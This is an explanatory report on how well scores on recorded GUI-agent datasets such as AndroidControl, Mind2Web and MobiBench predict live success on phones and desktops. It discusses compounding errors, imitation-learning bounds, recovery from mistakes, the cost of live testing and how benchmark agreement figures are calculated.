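# Whether static agent datasets predict performance in live environments

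## What recorded datasets and live tests measure

A GUI (graphical user interface) agent is an AI system that operates a phone, website or computer much as a person does, by looking at the screen and then tapping, clicking or typing. It starts from a goal in ordinary language, such as adding an alarm for 6 on Saturday mornings. *OSWorld* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual loop, in which the agent receives the current screen, issues one action and receives the resulting screen. The agent continues until it declares the task finished or impossible, or reaches a step limit, which was 15 in the paper's experiments. The sequence of screens and actions in one attempt is called a trajectory.

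Developers score these agents in two main ways. In offline evaluation, they compare an agent's proposed actions with a fixed dataset of recorded sessions, without carrying out the actions. In online evaluation, they let the agent act in a working app, site or computer that responds to its actions, and check whether it completed the task. *UI-TARS* (Qin, Ye and colleagues, 2025) describes offline evaluation as mainly a test of individual steps and online evaluation as a test of whole tasks.

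AndroidControl and Mind2Web are typical recorded datasets. *On the Effects of Data Scale on UI Control Agents* (Li, Bishop and colleagues, 2024) introduced AndroidControl, which holds 15,283 human demonstrations in 833 Android apps. *Mind2Web* (Deng, Gu and colleagues, 2023) collected 2,350 tasks on 137 real websites. Among live tests, *AndroidWorld* (Rawles, Clinckemaillie and colleagues, 2024) has 116 tasks across 20 apps on an emulator, a program that imitates a phone, and OSWorld has 369 desktop tasks in virtual machines. Recordings remain in use partly because they cover more apps, with 833 in AndroidControl against 20 in AndroidWorld. In October 2026, *Latent World Action Model for GUI Agents* still used AndroidControl to score single steps, alongside AndroidWorld for online execution.

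### One task in four tests

The tests differ most when an agent does something unexpected. Suppose a person records the alarm task in five steps: open the Clock app, tap the plus button, set the hour to 6, select Saturday, and save. One agent selects Saturday before setting the hour, which is harmless. Another taps the Timer tab by mistake at the second step and would have to navigate back.

A dataset with one reference path, the only sequence of actions it treats as correct, holds five screens and five answers for this task. At each step, the scoring program gives the agent the goal, the recorded screen and the recorded actions so far, then compares the agent's proposed action with the recorded one. *Scaling, Benchmarking, and Reasoning of Vision-Language Agents for Mobile GUI Navigation* (Qu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) counts a tap as correct if it lands inside the box around the right button,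 and typed text as correct only if it is identical to the recorded text.

The program never carries out the agent's proposed action. When the first agent picks Saturday early, the program marks the step wrong and shows the next recorded screen, on which the hour already reads 6. When the second agent taps Timer, the program also marks the step wrong, then shows the new-alarm screen as though the agent had tapped the plus button. If both agents do everything else as recorded, both score four out of five. The first agent would have set the alarm, but the recording does not show whether the second would have recovered. Li and colleagues accept some equivalent actions as correct, but they acknowledge that offline scoring fails to reward alternative routes and corrective actions.

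A graph-structured dataset joins recorded screens by the actions that lead from one to another. *ColorBench* (Song, Huang and colleagues, 2025) uses a graph built from sessions on real phones, in which each node is a screen state and each edge is an action such as a tap within a given box. If the graph includes both orders of setting the alarm, the agent that picks Saturday early reaches the same end by a different path. If it includes the Timer screen, the agent that strayed there can press "back". An action that nobody recorded needs an artificial response. *MobiFlow* (2026), a similar benchmark, can respond to an incorrect action by leaving the screen unchanged, showing a blank screen, or showing a prompt written for the task. These responses may not resemble what the real app would have done.

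A running copy is a working imitation of an app, with its own data and logic. In a copy of the Clock app, an agent could set an alarm for 6:10 and then find it in the list, even though no annotator recorded that alarm. A copy supports only what its builders implemented. *Trace2World* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) generates copies from recorded sessions, and in these copies unsupported controls stay visible but do nothing. A copy can also respond wrongly. Wang and colleagues give an example from Meituan, a Chinese delivery app, where tapping to disable "quick pay" opens a confirmation and leaves the setting unchanged. In a copy they built in the style of a rival method, the same tap switched the setting off at once, and a check on the final value still passed. An agent trained or tested in that copy would get credit for disabling quick pay without the confirmation, which does not work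 in the real app.

On a real device or a live website, every action has its real effect. If an agent asked to set an alarm for Saturday at 6 opens the Timer tab, it may go back or get lost, and testers can check at the end whether the alarm exists. The environment can also behave unexpectedly. Song and colleagues list slow page loads, sudden advertisements and, in apps that need a login, unintended payments, deleted data and leaked personal information. Testers have to delete the alarm before the next run, and most apps are harder to restore than a clock because actions can change data on a remote server or complete a purchase. Live services also change over time. *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (D'Oro, Silwal and colleagues, 2026) cites redesigned interfaces, A/B tests and changing data as reasons why results on them do not repeat.

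AndroidWorld and OSWorld avoid much of this by running real software inside a sandbox, an isolated system that testers can reset. This limits the choice of software. For AndroidWorld, Rawles and colleagues used open-source apps and apps that come with Android, all of which work without a login and keep their data on the device. A "live score" may therefore come from a sandbox, a real phone or a public website, and a recording could predict performance in one of these settings better than in another.

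### Step accuracy and task success rate

Step accuracy is the share of recorded steps at which the agent's proposed action matches an accepted one. Task success rate is the share of tasks the agent completes from start to finish. *Evaluation and Benchmarking of LLM Agents* (Mohammadi, Li and colleagues, 2025) calls task completion a predominant measure of agent performance, but notes the complaint that it gives little insight into why agents fail.

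Step accuracy and task success can differ widely, and can even rank two agents in opposite orders, because task success depends on how errors are spread across tasks. Suppose two agents each attempt ten tasks of five steps. The first makes a single error in each of five tasks, so it gets 45 of 50 steps right (90%) but finishes only five tasks without error (50%). The second gets every step wrong in two tasks and every step right in the other eight, so its step accuracy is lower, at 40 of 50 (80%), but it finishes eight tasks (80%).

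Li and colleagues calculate that if each step succeeds independently with probability *p*, a task of *n* steps succeeds with probability *pⁿ*. An agent then needs a step accuracy of 99% to complete a five-step task 95% of the time, since 0.99⁵ is about 0.95. With a step accuracy of 90%, it succeeds only 59% of the time. They call this the "weakest link effect" and note that the calculation assumes the agent can't recover from a mistake.

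Raising step accuracy to the power of the number of steps does not reliably give the task success rate. On one set of 252 Mind2Web test tasks, Deng and colleagues got 50.3% of steps right with one version of their agent and 52.0% with another built on a larger language model. However, the share of tasks with every step right fell from 7.1% to 5.2% with the larger model. That is a difference of about five tasks, which is weak evidence about which agent was better. The first agent's 7.1% is also much higher than its step accuracy would predict if steps were independent. Mind2Web tasks average 7.3 steps, and an agent with 50.3% accuracy on independent steps would complete a task of that length less than 1% of the time. The excess presumably comes partly from short tasks and partly from errors being concentrated in hard tasks.

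Those Mind2Web figures are offline scores, even for whole tasks, because "success" means matching the recording at every step. Live tests check the outcome instead. When the task is to send a text message, for example, AndroidWorld's code searches the phone's message database for the right text sent to the right number. An agent can therefore pass after making a mistake and correcting it, but it fails if it never presses "send", even if it matched every other recorded step.

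### Two meanings of "static"

Researchers use "static" to describe two different properties. A recorded dataset is static because the next screen is always the one in the file, whatever action the agent proposes. D'Oro and colleagues also call OSWorld static, although it responds to every click, because each of its tasks begins from a single fixed state. Rawles and colleagues similarly contrast interactive environments that have a "static test set" with AndroidWorld, where a program randomly chooses new names, times and messages for each task.

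The clearer term for this other property is a fixed start state. Its weakness is that when nothing varies, an agent can succeed by repeating a memorised sequence of actions. D'Oro and colleagues showed this with a script that replayed recorded successes without using any input from the screen. It scored 71.1% on OSWorld, against 70.6% for the frontier model whose runs it copied. (In 2024 the best model that Xie and colleagues tested scored about 12%.) The finding applies to responsive environments that always start the same way, and is not evidence about how well scores on recordings predict live ones, though it is easy to cite as such because both are called "static".

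These problems also need different remedies. Varying the starting data stops an agent from succeeding with a memorised script, but it doesn't make a recording respond to the agent's actions. Adding recorded branches lets the agent take different paths, though still from the same starting point. In ColorBench, for example, an agent can move among recorded screens, but every task begins from the same home screen.

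### Four things a score might predict

Whether an offline score predicts live performance can mean at least four things, and a score that is good for one purpose can be useless for another. Someone deciding whether to deploy an agent may want its live success rate. Someone choosing between agents needs only their ranking. An engineer wants to know why an agent fails, and a team training an agent wants to know whether the new version is better than the old one.

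Researchers usually report two statistics, which concern agents' success rates and their ranking. The invented numbers below show four agents' step accuracy on recordings and their success rates in two live tests, X and Y.

| Agent | Step accuracy on recordings | Success in live test X | Success in live test Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 10% | 20% |
| B | 70% | 12% | 41% |
| C | 80% | 14% | 39% |
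| D | 90% | 60% | 60% |

Rank correlation measures how similarly two sets of scores rank the same agents. It runs from -1 (exactly reversed) through 0 (no relation) to 1 (identical). The common version, Spearman's, is 1 − 6Σ*d*²/(*n*(*n*² − 1)), where *d* is the difference between an agent's two ranks and *n* is the number of agents. In test X the order is the same as on the recordings, so every *d* is 0 and the correlation is 1. In test Y agents B and C swap places, so Σ*d*² is 2 and the correlation falls to 0.8.

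R² is the share of the variation in live success that a straight line fitted to the test scores accounts for, so an R² of 1 means that every agent falls on the line. Test X ranks the agents perfectly but has an R² of only 0.67, and its best-fitting line predicts 32% for agent C, which achieved 14%. Test Y has a higher R² of 0.87 despite its worse ranking, and its line misses no agent by more than 7 points. Swapping B and C lowers Test Y's rank correlation considerably, although their live success rates differ by only two points.

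Either statistic can be high even when the two scores are far apart. Agent A's step accuracy of 60% and live success rate of 10% or 20% would be compatible with a perfect correlation. To turn an offline score into an expected success rate, a tester also needs the fitted line and must assume that it holds for agents outside the sample. Small samples can also produce a strong result by chance. Four agents can be ranked in only 24 orders, so an offline score unrelated to live performance would still rank them perfectly about 4% of the time. Qu and colleagues used both statistics to compare offline scores with AndroidWorld success for six models.

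Comparing the causes of failure requires looking at individual tasks. Song and colleagues ran some of the same tasks on a phone and on their graph, and published examples of what went wrong in each. When the task was to find a restaurant and navigate there with a particular map app, the agent failed to switch to that app in both settings. In another task, the agent tapped an advertisement on the real phone but failed to search for the food on the graph, so an engineer who saw only the graph result would not have learned about the problem with the advertisement.

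Whether a new version of an agent is better is perhaps the hardest of the four to predict, because the differences are small. The live scores of unrelated agents may span fifty points, while a round of training might change success by three, which is three or four of AndroidWorld's 116 tasks. For an agent that succeeds about half the time, the standard error of a single run is about 4.6 points even if the tasks are independent, and D'Oro and colleagues argue that they are not, since tasks within one app share menus and screens. The live score may then be too noisy to confirm an improvement predicted by the offline score. Offline scores are less noisy because recordings contain thousands of steps, but an agent trained on similar recordings can also gain step accuracy by learning the annotators' habits, such as setting the hour before the day, without completing any more tasks.

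## The case that only live interaction can measure an agent

The central argument for live testing is that an agent's success depends partly on screens that a recorded dataset lacks, such as those that follow the agent's own mistakes or a sudden pop-up. Two agents could therefore propose the same action on every recorded screen and still have very different success rates on a real phone. Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) object in *How GUI Agents Fail* that matching actions step by step reduces phone control to imitating a recorded session and ignores an agent's ability to recover. Qu and colleagues point out that offline scores assume the agent stays on the recorded path and that a history rebuilt from the recording can stand in for the agent's own. If those assumptions fail badly, more recordings of the same kind won't help, because a competent person's session doesn't show how a particular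 agent handles its own mistakes.

### How errors compound

Li and colleagues calculate that an agent with a step success rate of 0.95 completes a 13-step task with probability 0.51, assuming that steps are independent and any error fails the task. Lowering the step success rate by five points, to 0.90, lowers the probability of completing the task by 26 points, to about 0.25.

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) uses the same reasoning to calculate how long a task an agent can complete. If each step succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of completing a task falls to *s* after about ln(*s*)/ln(*p*) steps. An agent therefore has an even chance of completing a task of about 7 steps if *p* is 0.90, 14 steps if it is 0.95, and 69 steps if it is 0.99. For very accurate agents, a small error in measuring step accuracy leads to a large error in predicting success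 on long tasks.

The figures also change greatly if the agent can notice a failed step and try again. With one retry, a step that works 90% of the time fails only if both attempts fail, which has a probability of 0.01. Success over 13 steps then rises from 0.25 to about 0.88. An agent with a step success of 0.95 that never retries would complete all 13 steps with a probability of only 0.51, but the agent that retries would score lower on step accuracy measured on a recording.

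The retry calculation assumes that errors at different steps are independent, that a second attempt is as likely to work as the first, and that the agent recognises every failure. It also assumes that failures can be reversed, which isn't true of a message sent to the wrong person. *Towards the Harness of Embodied Agents* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a report on controlling robots, gives a formula for agents that sometimes misjudge their own steps. Suppose the agent judges each attempt correctly with probability *α*, and a step counts as complete only if it worked and the agent recognised this. An attempt then leads to a retry with probability *r* = *p*(1 − *α*) + (1 − *p*)*α*, and a step with one retry succeeds with probability *pα*(1 + *r*). Over 13 steps, this gives the following success rates.

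| Step success | No retry | One retry, every attempt judged correctly | One retry, 90% judged correctly | One retry, 80% judged correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.25 | 0.88 | 0.56 | 0.28 |
| 0.95 | 0.51 | 0.97 | 0.72 | 0.42 |

When step success is 0.90, an agent that misjudges a fifth of its attempts gains almost nothing from retrying. At 0.95, it does worse than if it had never checked its steps, because it so often rejects ones that worked. Recovery depends on the agent recognising its own errors, a separate skill that step accuracy does not measure. A live test measures the combined effect without requiring estimates of *p* or *α*.

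### Ross and Bagnell's result

One mistake can make others more likely if it takes the agent somewhere unfamiliar. *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) studied this problem in systems that learn by copying an expert, and showed that the cost of errors can grow with the square of the task's length. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) restates the result for a system that errs with probability *ε* on the states the expert visits, where each step has a cost between 0 and 1. Over *T* steps, the system's total cost can exceed the expert's by as much as *T*²*ε*.

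The squared term arises because *ε* measures the error rate only in states the expert visits. At each of the *T* steps, the system has a chance of about *ε* of making its first mistake. It may then face situations unlike any in the expert's sessions and could get every remaining step wrong. Up to *T* steps may remain, so the expected loss is at most *T* × *ε* × *T*. If mistakes had no effect on later steps, it would be only *Tε*. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) attributes the squared term to an inability to get back on track, and adds that the loss cannot exceed *T*.

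Over 13 steps with an *ε* of 0.05, an agent makes 0.65 wrong moves on average if its errors are independent, and about 3.8 if its first mistake makes every later move wrong. The bound is 8.5, so it is loose in this case, although Ross and colleagues point to problems in which the number of wrong moves does grow quadratically with the number of steps.

Recovery can reduce the cost. Suppose that a wrong action adds at most *u* to the cost of the task if the expert takes over immediately. Ross and colleagues prove that the excess cost is then at most *uTε*, which grows only linearly with *T*. But here *ε* is the error rate on the states that the system itself reaches, and a recording of an expert can only be used to measure the error rate on the expert's states. A "back" button therefore doesn't make an offline score reliable by itself, because the agent must also press it at the right time,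 on screens that the dataset may not include.

The squared term also disappears when testers care only whether the task succeeded. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) gives a general bound proportional to *R* × *T* × *ε*, where *R* is the largest total reward at stake. If every step can lose a point, *R* equals *T* and the bound is quadratic in *T*. If the whole task is worth one point, the bound is proportional to *Tε*, because an agent that copies a successful expert can fail only if it departs from the expert's actions at least once, and the probability of that is at most *Tε*.

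Ross and Bagnell's result gives very high offline scores some predictive value. An agent with 99% step accuracy should complete at least 87% of the 13-step tasks that the expert completes, provided that the live app shows the same screens as the recording and the agent's history is equivalent. With 95% accuracy the guaranteed minimum is only 35%, and with 90% there is no guarantee. The result is therefore a reason to be very uncertain about how agents with middling step accuracy will perform live, but it does not predict that their success will collapse.

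### The agent's own history

An agent scored on a recording is also given the annotator's earlier actions as its history. *UI-S1* (2025), which introduces a training method for GUI agents, notes that in real use each decision depends on the agent's own earlier outputs, and gives this mismatch as a reason why agents trained on fixed sessions fail over many turns.

Sinha and colleagues tested how errors in a language model's history affect its later accuracy. They gave models a dictionary that paired words with numbers, then supplied one word per turn and asked for a running total. They also rewrote the models' earlier answers so that a chosen share of them was wrong. Models were less accurate at turn 100 when the history contained more errors. Models with more than 200 billion parameters were nearly perfect with an error-free history, but they also got worse as errors increased. Since an offline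 test always supplies an error-free history, it would overstate how well such models perform late in a real task.

However, Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering showed no such effect, even when every earlier answer was wrong. The problem may therefore be much smaller for agents built on reasoning models. This remains uncertain because the experiment's task, keeping a running total, is far simpler than using an app, where a mistake changes the screen as well as the written history.

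Qu and colleagues' semi-online evaluation corrects part of the mismatch. When the agent's action exactly matches the recorded one, the scoring program keeps the agent's action and reasoning in the history. Otherwise, it substitutes the recorded step. The agent can therefore build on its own reasoning, but it never has to deal with its own mistakes.

### How often successful agents leave the path

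Recordings cannot show whether an agent that strays would recover, but this would matter little if such recoveries were rare. Zhang and colleagues built a benchmark called GraceBench to measure how often they happen on physical Android phones. They ran eleven models on 169 tasks in ten mostly Chinese apps, with a limit of 15 actions. Each model attempted every task twice, once with a short statement of the goal and once with detailed instructions, for a total of 3,718 runs.

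Zhang and colleagues had AI models label each step by comparing video of the phone's screen with a graph of the app's screens. A step counted as a deviation if it left the part of the graph relevant to the task. That part included alternative valid routes, but some deviations may still have been valid routes that nobody had added to the graph. Human experts checked 3,487 steps. Their agreement with the labels was about 0.80 for deviations and 0.87 for loops, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce.

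Of the 1,294 successful runs, 663 (51%) contained at least one deviation or loop. Deviations occurred in 37% of successes with detailed instructions and 46% of those with short ones. A dataset with a single reference path could not have reproduced these runs, because it shows the next recorded screen whatever the agent does. The agent cannot loop and never has to recover from a deviation, so it gets no credit for being able to recover.

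Recovery was also associated with success. Zhang and colleagues compared runs of the same task that had strayed from a valid path at a similar point, after similar progress. About 26% of those that returned to a valid path within three steps succeeded, compared with 13% of those that did not. The difference may partly reflect how serious the errors were, since minor errors are easier to undo and do less damage. Even among the 1,301 runs that recovered from every deviation, only 408 succeeded.

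### Screens that change on their own

An agent's environment can also change without the agent acting. A typical recording keeps one screenshot per step and omits whatever happened in between. *Benchmarking and Improving GUI Agents in High-Dynamic Environments* (Liu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) introduces DynamicGUIBench, which tests agents on such changes. It has 149 desktop tasks in ten application categories and runs on top of OSWorld. In some tasks a warning interrupts the work, while in others an inbox reorders itself or the agent needs information that was visible only briefly. In one example, a prompt to click "Refresh" appears after a cache error and then vanishes. An agent that missed the prompt kept clicking "Login" until it failed.

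The best existing agent, based on the small open model Qwen3-VL-8B, completed 15.1% of the tasks. Liu and colleagues' agent, which uses the same model but also examines video of the session, completed 22.1%. Adding selected video frames to show the missing moments raised success only from 15.1% to 17.4%, a gain of three or four tasks. Most of the remaining improvement came from adding a second model to review progress. The agents were mostly small models or models from 2025, so the low scores are not a guide to what the best agents of late 2026 can do.

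Results on DynamicGUIBench hint that changing screens can affect rankings. Liu and colleagues list scores for four models on both DynamicGUIBench and OSWorld, with a limit of 50 steps. UI-TARS-1.5-7B came first on OSWorld, with 27.2%, and last on DynamicGUIBench, with 8.1%. But the bottom three on DynamicGUIBench were within four tasks of one another, and the two sets of tasks differ in other ways. Both benchmarks are also interactive, so the comparison shows that a live test can miss problems with changing screens too if its own screens stay still between actions.

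Sandboxes leave out much else that happens on a real phone. The *BlueLM-GUI Technical Report* (Ye, Han and colleagues, 2026) describes a phone agent developed at vivo, a Chinese phone maker. It lists CAPTCHAs, pop-up advertisements, unstable networks, account states and differing app versions among the conditions that cause failures in real use and that sandboxes cannot reproduce. By this reasoning, even an AndroidWorld score only partly substitutes for a test on real phones with ordinary apps.

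### Evidence from training

Ye and colleagues also ran an experiment that supporters of live testing can cite. They trained two versions of one model further by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries actions and becomes more likely to repeat those that earn a reward. One version trained on sessions collected in advance, and nobody carried out the actions it proposed. For the other, every action took effect and returned the real next screen. Ye and colleagues report using the same algorithm for both.

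The starting model completed 74.9% of the tasks in Ye and colleagues' phone benchmark. It completed 73.9% after training on fixed sessions and 82.0% after training on real devices. Ye and colleagues argue that this happens because the next screen in a recorded session is fixed, so once the model starts to behave differently from the recording, the training signal no longer reflects the consequences of its choices.

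This evidence is about improving agents and bears only indirectly on measuring them. A vocabulary test may rank language students by fluency quite well, even though memorising its answers would not teach anyone to speak. Recordings could likewise be poor material for reinforcement learning and still rank finished agents correctly. The comparison gives only live success rates, and offline scores would have made it more informative about measurement. If step accuracy had risen during training on fixed sessions while live success fell, the two measures would clearly have diverged.

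The experiment also does not show that agents cannot learn from recordings. The base model had completed only 36.6% of the same benchmark, and training largely on recorded sessions had raised that to 74.9% before reinforcement learning began. Foster and colleagues also prove that, under certain conditions, learning from an expert's recorded sessions can be as efficient as learning with live access to the expert. One condition is that the model can represent the expert's behaviour exactly, which may not hold for a phone agent.

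Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *GUI-Libra* that offline step scores were weak predictors of live success during reinforcement learning, partly because only the recorded action counts as correct, even where several would work. Prediction improved when they penalised the model for moving too far from its starting behaviour. This supports the argument for live testing, since an agent that drifts further from that behaviour is likely to reach more screens that the recording lacks. It also suggests that offline scores can help compare similar versions of one agent. Yang and colleagues trained only on existing recordings, and their two main models still gained 15.6 and 12.2 points on AndroidWorld over the models they started from.

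### What defenders of recordings can reply

Defenders of recordings can accept most of these points and still reply that they give reasons to expect error without showing how large it is or whether it changes which agent ranks higher. If every agent recovered from mistakes equally well, live success would differ from what the simple arithmetic predicts, but the agent with better step accuracy would still rank higher. The ranking changes only when agents differ in recovery, or in some other skill that recordings miss, by enough to outweigh the difference in step accuracy. The earlier hypothetical example of an agent that retries and one that never does shows only that such a change is possible.

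GraceBench gives the defenders some support. With detailed instructions, the share of deviations from which a model recovered ranged from 56% to 82%. Yet the model with the lowest share, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, had the highest success rate, at 64%. Across the eleven models, the rank correlation between recovery and success was about -0.63. Strong models may stray only in difficult places, where recovering is harder, so this doesn't mean recovery is harmful. But ranking the models by how rarely they strayed almost reproduced their ranking by success, with a correlation of 0.94 for detailed instructions and 0.88 for short ones.

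Staying on a valid path is roughly what step accuracy is meant to measure, so scoring these models against a recording might have ranked them well, even though half of their successes included detours. But Zhang and colleagues measured straying in live runs, including the steps after an agent had gone wrong, and a failing agent has more chances to stray. An offline score would have to predict success without that information.

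## The case for recorded datasets that accept several correct actions

Supporters of recorded datasets can accept that live tests measure more and still argue that they are often too slow, costly or risky to run. They can also fix one of the best-known faults of recordings, which is that a dataset with one reference path marks valid alternatives as wrong. To address this, *MobiBench* (Im, Jo et al., 2025) lists several correct actions for each recorded step on phones, and *OpenCUA* (Wang, Wang et al., 2025) does the same for desktop computers.

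### The practical argument

Live testing is hardest on commercial apps. Sui, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *AndroidDaily*, tested twelve models on 350 tasks in 94 closed-source Android apps, including shopping, travel and video apps. They used real phones and allowed up to 60 steps and 40 minutes per task. If every task took the full 40 minutes, testing one model on a single phone would take nearly ten days. Testers logged in to accounts and prepared the app before each session, and a person watched during the session for problems such as the screen switching off. Because the runs took so long, Sui and colleagues ran each task only once per model and could not estimate how much the scores vary. They also call their success rates a snapshot, because the apps keep changing.

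They also had to guard against real consequences, so they used dedicated accounts, counted forbidden actions such as making a final payment as failures, and kept an operator ready to stop a run. An agent tested on a recording cannot buy, delete or send anything.

Lyu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *PersonalAlign*, tested agents mainly offline for similar reasons. Their tasks require an agent to infer a user's intent from their past phone use, and the main part of their dataset covers 130 everyday apps. Many of these apps won't run on emulators because of privacy and security restrictions, so a live test would need physical phones. Software could not check whether the agent had done what the user wanted, so a person would have to inspect every run. Results would also vary with the phone model and app version. Lyu and colleagues accept that live testing suits tasks with several valid routes,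 but they judged it too unstable and too hard to scale.

Such problems can lead researchers to drop popular apps from live tests. *Improving Proficiency and Efficiency of Android GUI Agents via Self-Generating Tool Actions* (2026) excluded Instagram and Walmart tasks from one of its live benchmarks to keep it stable, because remote servers control those apps. MobiBench, which uses recordings, has ten Instagram and nine Walmart tasks. *ElderBench* (2026), a benchmark of phone agents for older adults, added an offline set to avoid the effects of account states, changing content and login restrictions.

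Speed matters most while a team is developing an agent and comparing many versions. The *Step-GUI Technical Report* (2025) describes a recorded set of 3,146 actions for quick testing, alongside 235 live tasks. Im and colleagues estimate that live testing is about five times slower than offline testing.

Tests on recordings are also easier to repeat, because every agent sees the same screens. Wang and colleagues ran one of their models on OSWorld 16 times with random sampling turned off. It completed 20.1% of tasks in a single run but 38.6% at least once across the 16 runs, even though the starting conditions differed only in details such as the system date. Average scores were steadier than results on individual tasks. In three runs of OpenCUA-7B, another of their models, the success rate ranged only from 23.0% to 26.2% with a limit of 15 steps.

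The arguments about speed and repeatability are weaker when the alternative is a sandbox. Xie and colleagues reported in July 2025 that cloud support had cut the time for a full OSWorld evaluation to within an hour. *cua-speedrun* (Aggarwal, Jang and colleagues, 2026) reduced evaluation time by 85% by selecting 50 of 295 OSWorld tasks. This subset kept agents in nearly the same order, with a rank correlation of at least 0.95. GPT-6 Astra scored 90.8% on it, ± 1.8 points across five runs. The method saved much less time on the harder OSWorld 2.0, where it needed 52 of 63 tasks.

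Live tests of long tasks can still be expensive. Aggarwal and colleagues put the cost of running GPT-5.4 on one benchmark of long desktop tasks at about $4,000. Recordings would remove only part of this cost, because the tester would still pay for the model's answer at every step. The practical case for recordings is therefore strongest for commercial apps with logins, which sandboxes mostly leave out.

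### What a single accepted answer misses

Yang and colleagues explain formally why matching one recorded action can be misleading. On any screen, the probability that an agent chooses a valid action is the probability that it chooses the recorded action plus the probability that it chooses another valid one. A dataset that accepts only the recorded action measures only the first probability. Suppose one agent chooses the recorded action 60% of the time and another valid action 25% of the time, while a second agent chooses the recorded action 70% of the time and is otherwise wrong. The second agent scores higher, 70% against 60%, although the first acts correctly more often, 85% against 70%.

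Listing the valid alternatives in a recorded dataset would prevent correct actions from being scored as errors, but it would not add the screens that an agent reaches by leaving the recorded path or fix badly written tasks. *AndroidControl-Curated* (2025), a revision of the AndroidControl dataset, identified unclear instructions and incorrect answers in the original, as well as steps with several valid actions.

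### How MobiBench works

MobiBench has one default path for each task, but lists an average of 2.95 correct actions at each step. In the earlier alarm example, the default path sets the hour before selecting Saturday. If an agent selects Saturday first, and the annotators listed that action as valid, the scoring program marks the step correct. It then shows the next screen on the default path, where the hour is set to 6 and Saturday is still unselected, so the agent has to select Saturday again. The program also rewrites the agent's history as though the agent had set the hour, because otherwise the history would contradict the screen.

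The agent passes the task if it chooses a listed action at every step, including declaring the task finished at the end, and fails otherwise.

Im and colleagues chose this design because the number of complete paths multiplies with each choice. They estimate that recording every valid path for the AndroidWorld tasks would mean visiting about 6,533 pages, compared with 991 for the default paths alone. Their design assumes that choosing a valid action at every step amounts to following a correct path. This assumption can fail when an agent starts on a valid route it could not finish, because the program returns it to the default path before it reaches the difficult part.

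They built the dataset in four stages:

1. They took tasks and default paths from four existing sources: LlamaTouch, MobileGPT, Meta-GUI and AndroidWorld.
2. Two language models, OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, proposed actions that could advance each task.
3. Human annotators added valid actions that the models had missed and removed wrong ones.
4. Three annotators independently checked each step, and a majority vote decided which actions to accept.

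The 27 annotators were not experts. In pilot studies, annotators found it hard to pick a single best action, but they were good at extending and correcting an existing list. The finished dataset has 508 tasks in 66 apps, with 4,173 screenshots and 12,339 accepted actions.

Im and colleagues contrast this with AndroidWorld, whose 116 tasks required 17,458 lines of code, or about 150 per task, written by people who understood the apps' internal workings. The comparison somewhat overstates MobiBench's advantage, because the page counts leave out the work of listing and checking the alternatives on every screen, and AndroidWorld's code can also generate new versions of each task.

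### Testing MobiBench against live results

To check the scores, Im and colleagues tested one agent, m3a running on GPT-4.1, on 105 AndroidWorld tasks. They scored it on recordings with one accepted path, on recordings with several accepted actions, and in live runs using AndroidWorld's own checks. Three human judges also reviewed full records of the agent's runs and agreed 93% of the time. The results below are averages over three runs. "Simple" tasks average up to 25 elements per screen, "moderate" tasks 26 to 40, and "complex" tasks more than 40.

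| Scoring method | All 105 tasks | Simple (43) | Moderate (46) | Complex (16) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recording, one accepted path | 16.18% | 20.93% | 6.50% | 29.16% |
| Recording, several accepted actions | 33.97% | 41.86% | 21.73% | 47.91% |
| Live, AndroidWorld's checks | 30.63% | 44.57% | 23.18% | 14.58% |
| Live, human judges | 32.27% | 46.51% | 24.39% | 17.36% |

Accepting several actions doubled the offline score and brought it within two points of the human judges' figure. Nearly half of the runs that passed with several accepted actions also passed with one, which shows that the agent often makes the same choices as the annotators. Im and colleagues warn that a dataset with one answer could penalise a valid action up to 66% of the time, but this figure (1 − 1/2.95) assumes that agents choose at random among valid actions. If they did, almost no run would match a single path from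 start to finish.

The paper's headline result is that MobiBench achieves "94.72% agreement with human evaluators". This number compares overall success rates; it is not the share of tasks on which the dataset and the judges reached the same verdict. MobiBench's success rate of 33.97% differs from the judges' 32.27% by 5.3% of the judges' figure, and subtracting that from 100% gives 94.7%. The same calculation reproduces, to within rounding, the paper's agreement figures for the other two methods, 50.15% for the single path and 94.90% for AndroidWorld's checks.

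Two methods that each pass about a third of the tasks could pass entirely different ones. The published figures allow for agreement between MobiBench and the judges on anywhere from 34% to about 92% of tasks. The upper limit comes from the results for each type of screen. MobiBench passed about five more of the 16 complex tasks than the judges did and about three fewer of the other 89, so they disagreed on at least about eight tasks. These differences partly cancelled out in the total.

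Im and colleagues acknowledge the problem with complex tasks, where MobiBench gave 47.91% and the judges gave 17.36%. They explain that annotators tend to record the shortest route. If an agent chooses a longer valid route, MobiBench returns it to the short one at the next step, so the agent never has to complete the longer one.

This explanation is plausible but probably incomplete. Even with one accepted path, the recordings gave a score of 29.16% on complex tasks, compared with the judges' 17.36%. An agent passes that test only if it chooses the recorded action at every step, so being returned to a shorter route cannot have helped it. The difference is about two tasks and may be due to chance. Other possible causes are that the recording gives the agent a cleaner history than its own, or that the live apps behaved unexpectedly.

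MobiBench also has a fault that lowers scores, since one wrong action fails the task. Im and colleagues say that it therefore cannot test whether an agent recovers from a mistake, and that it also cannot test how an agent handles crashes, pop-ups and advertisements. They suggest adding recordings that contain occasional errors. The overall scores may match closely because short routes make tasks easier, the ban on mistakes makes them harder, and the two effects roughly cancel. That balance could be quite different for an agent that makes more detours and recovers from them, as agents did in half of GraceBench's successful runs. The validation used only one agent, so it gives no evidence about whether MobiBench ranks agents correctly.

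### Comparing versions of an agent

Im and colleagues used the full dataset to compare eleven agent configurations on each of three GPT-4.1 models. They varied how the agent received the screen, how it remembered earlier steps, how it reasoned and whether it reviewed its own actions. With the largest model, success ranged from 4.72% when the agent saw only a screenshot to 42.72% when it also received a text description of the screen and summarised each step afterwards. Testing the best configuration cost about $0.16 per task, or $79 for all 508 tasks.

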